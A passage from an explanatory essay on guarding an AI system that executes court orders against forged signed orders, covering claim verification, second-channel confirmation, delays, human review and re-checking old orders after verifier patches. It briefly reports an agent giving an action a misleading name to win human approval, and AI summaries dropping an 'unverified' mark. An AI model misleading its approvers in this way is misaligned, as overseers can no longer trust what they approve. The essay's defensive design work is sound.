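PCM also gives one of three results for a claim such as "a manager approved this refund". The claim is "proven" only if someone other than the sending agent recorded the evidence, "unproven" if the evidence is missing or too weak, and "failed" if the evidence is malformed or contradicts the claim. Of the 712 false messages in Ghosh's test, PCM rejected 626, wrongly accepted ten, and let through 76 marked as unproven. Those 76 are harmless only if the receiver heeds the mark. Hu's experiments, in which summaries dropped the word "unverified", suggest that the program that releases a payment should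 read the result directly instead of relying on the AI's account of it.

### Limits on what a valid order can do

These remedies all reduce the number of forgeries that pass, but none stops every forgery. The company can also limit the harm from a forgery that passes, though each limit hinders genuine orders when they are urgent.

| Limit | What it does | Cost when a genuine order is urgent |
|---|---|---|
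| Confirmation | The AI asks the court through a second channel | Nothing happens until someone at the court answers |
| Delay | The AI announces the action and waits | The harm the court wanted to prevent may occur |
| Reversible first step | The AI does something it can undo, then confirms | Small, if such a step exists |
| Human review | A person must approve the action | The company needs trained staff on call day and night |

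In the earlier example, two of the year's four extraordinary orders with valid signatures were forged. If a telephone call exposed 95% of forgeries and wrongly blocked 5% of genuine orders, an average of 1.9 genuine orders and 0.1 forged ones would get through, so 95% of the orders the AI carried out would be genuine.

This works only if the second channel doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. An AI that confirmed an order on the court's website would have gained nothing during CurveBall if the same Windows library checked both the order and the website. The telephone number must come from the company's own records, since a forger can print any number on an order. The person who answers should also confirm the order's details, because a court clerk who says only that "an order was sent today" hasn't confirmed what the order says. Ghosh gives a similar example, in which an agent names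 an action "refund-81-approved" and gets a person to approve it, although the action only reads a file.

Delay helps only if someone is watching who could recognise a forgery. It is worth the wait if

(chance the order is forged) × (chance someone notices in time) × (harm prevented)

is greater than the chance that the order is genuine times the cost of waiting. Suppose 1% of such orders are forged, someone would notice 80% of the time, and a forgery would do $10 million of damage. The first quantity is $80,000. Waiting is then worthwhile as long as it costs less than about $81,000 for a genuine order.

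Freezing an account is urgent because the owner could empty it within minutes. The AI can block outgoing payments at once and lift the block after 24 hours unless the court confirms the order, so a forged order would block payments for at most a day. Even a temporary shutdown of a power station could do harm. The AI could alert the operators and prepare the shutdown while it calls the court, but in a real emergency even a ten-minute call could take too long. A staffed emergency line at the court would shorten the wait, but it would need funding.

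The company and the courts should decide in advance which actions need confirmation. If orders marked "urgent" could skip confirmation, forgers would mark theirs urgent. A daily cap on routine actions also helps, but only against many forged orders arriving at once. An attacker who spread 200 forged account freezes over a year would add only about one every two days to the 27 genuine orders the AI receives daily.

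People can carefully review two extraordinary orders a year. If they had to approve all 27 orders a day, they would probably soon approve them without reading them. Reviewers should see the exact text that the verifier checked, not the AI's summary. The court or another outside body should make the final decision, because the company's own staff may want to block an order.

### Patches and old orders

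Attackers broke into Fortinet's products within three days of the public warning, so a company needs to know in advance which programs check signatures for it, including those run by suppliers, and which libraries they use. If no patch is available yet, the company can require confirmation for every order that depends on the faulty library, which is slow but keeps the AI working.

Updating immediately has its own risk. OpenSSL's 2015 certificate flaw and Botan's copied-name flaw existed only in new releases, so only those who had updated were vulnerable. A company could install security fixes at once but, for other updates, run the old and new versions together for a few weeks and accept an order only if both accept its signature. The older versions would have rejected forgeries that exploited either flaw.

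Patching a verifier doesn't undo what an AI has already done on forged orders. To find those forgeries later, the company running the AI must keep each original file with its certificates, its arrival time and the version of the verifier that accepted it. After a fix, the company can run the old files through the corrected verifier. A forgery that used the signature of two zeros that Java once accepted would fail immediately. A company that had kept its signed ruby-saml messages could also have checked them again, instead of searching its logs for suspicious logins.

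The new check has to use the date the order arrived, because many certificates will have expired since then. It also won't catch forgeries made with bad keys, so after the eMudhra disclosure, a company would have had to search its files for the eight weak keys.

If an old order fails the new check, the AI should ask the court before reversing it. Updated verifiers sometimes reject genuine signatures, so an AI that automatically reversed every order that failed could release hundreds of properly frozen accounts in one night.
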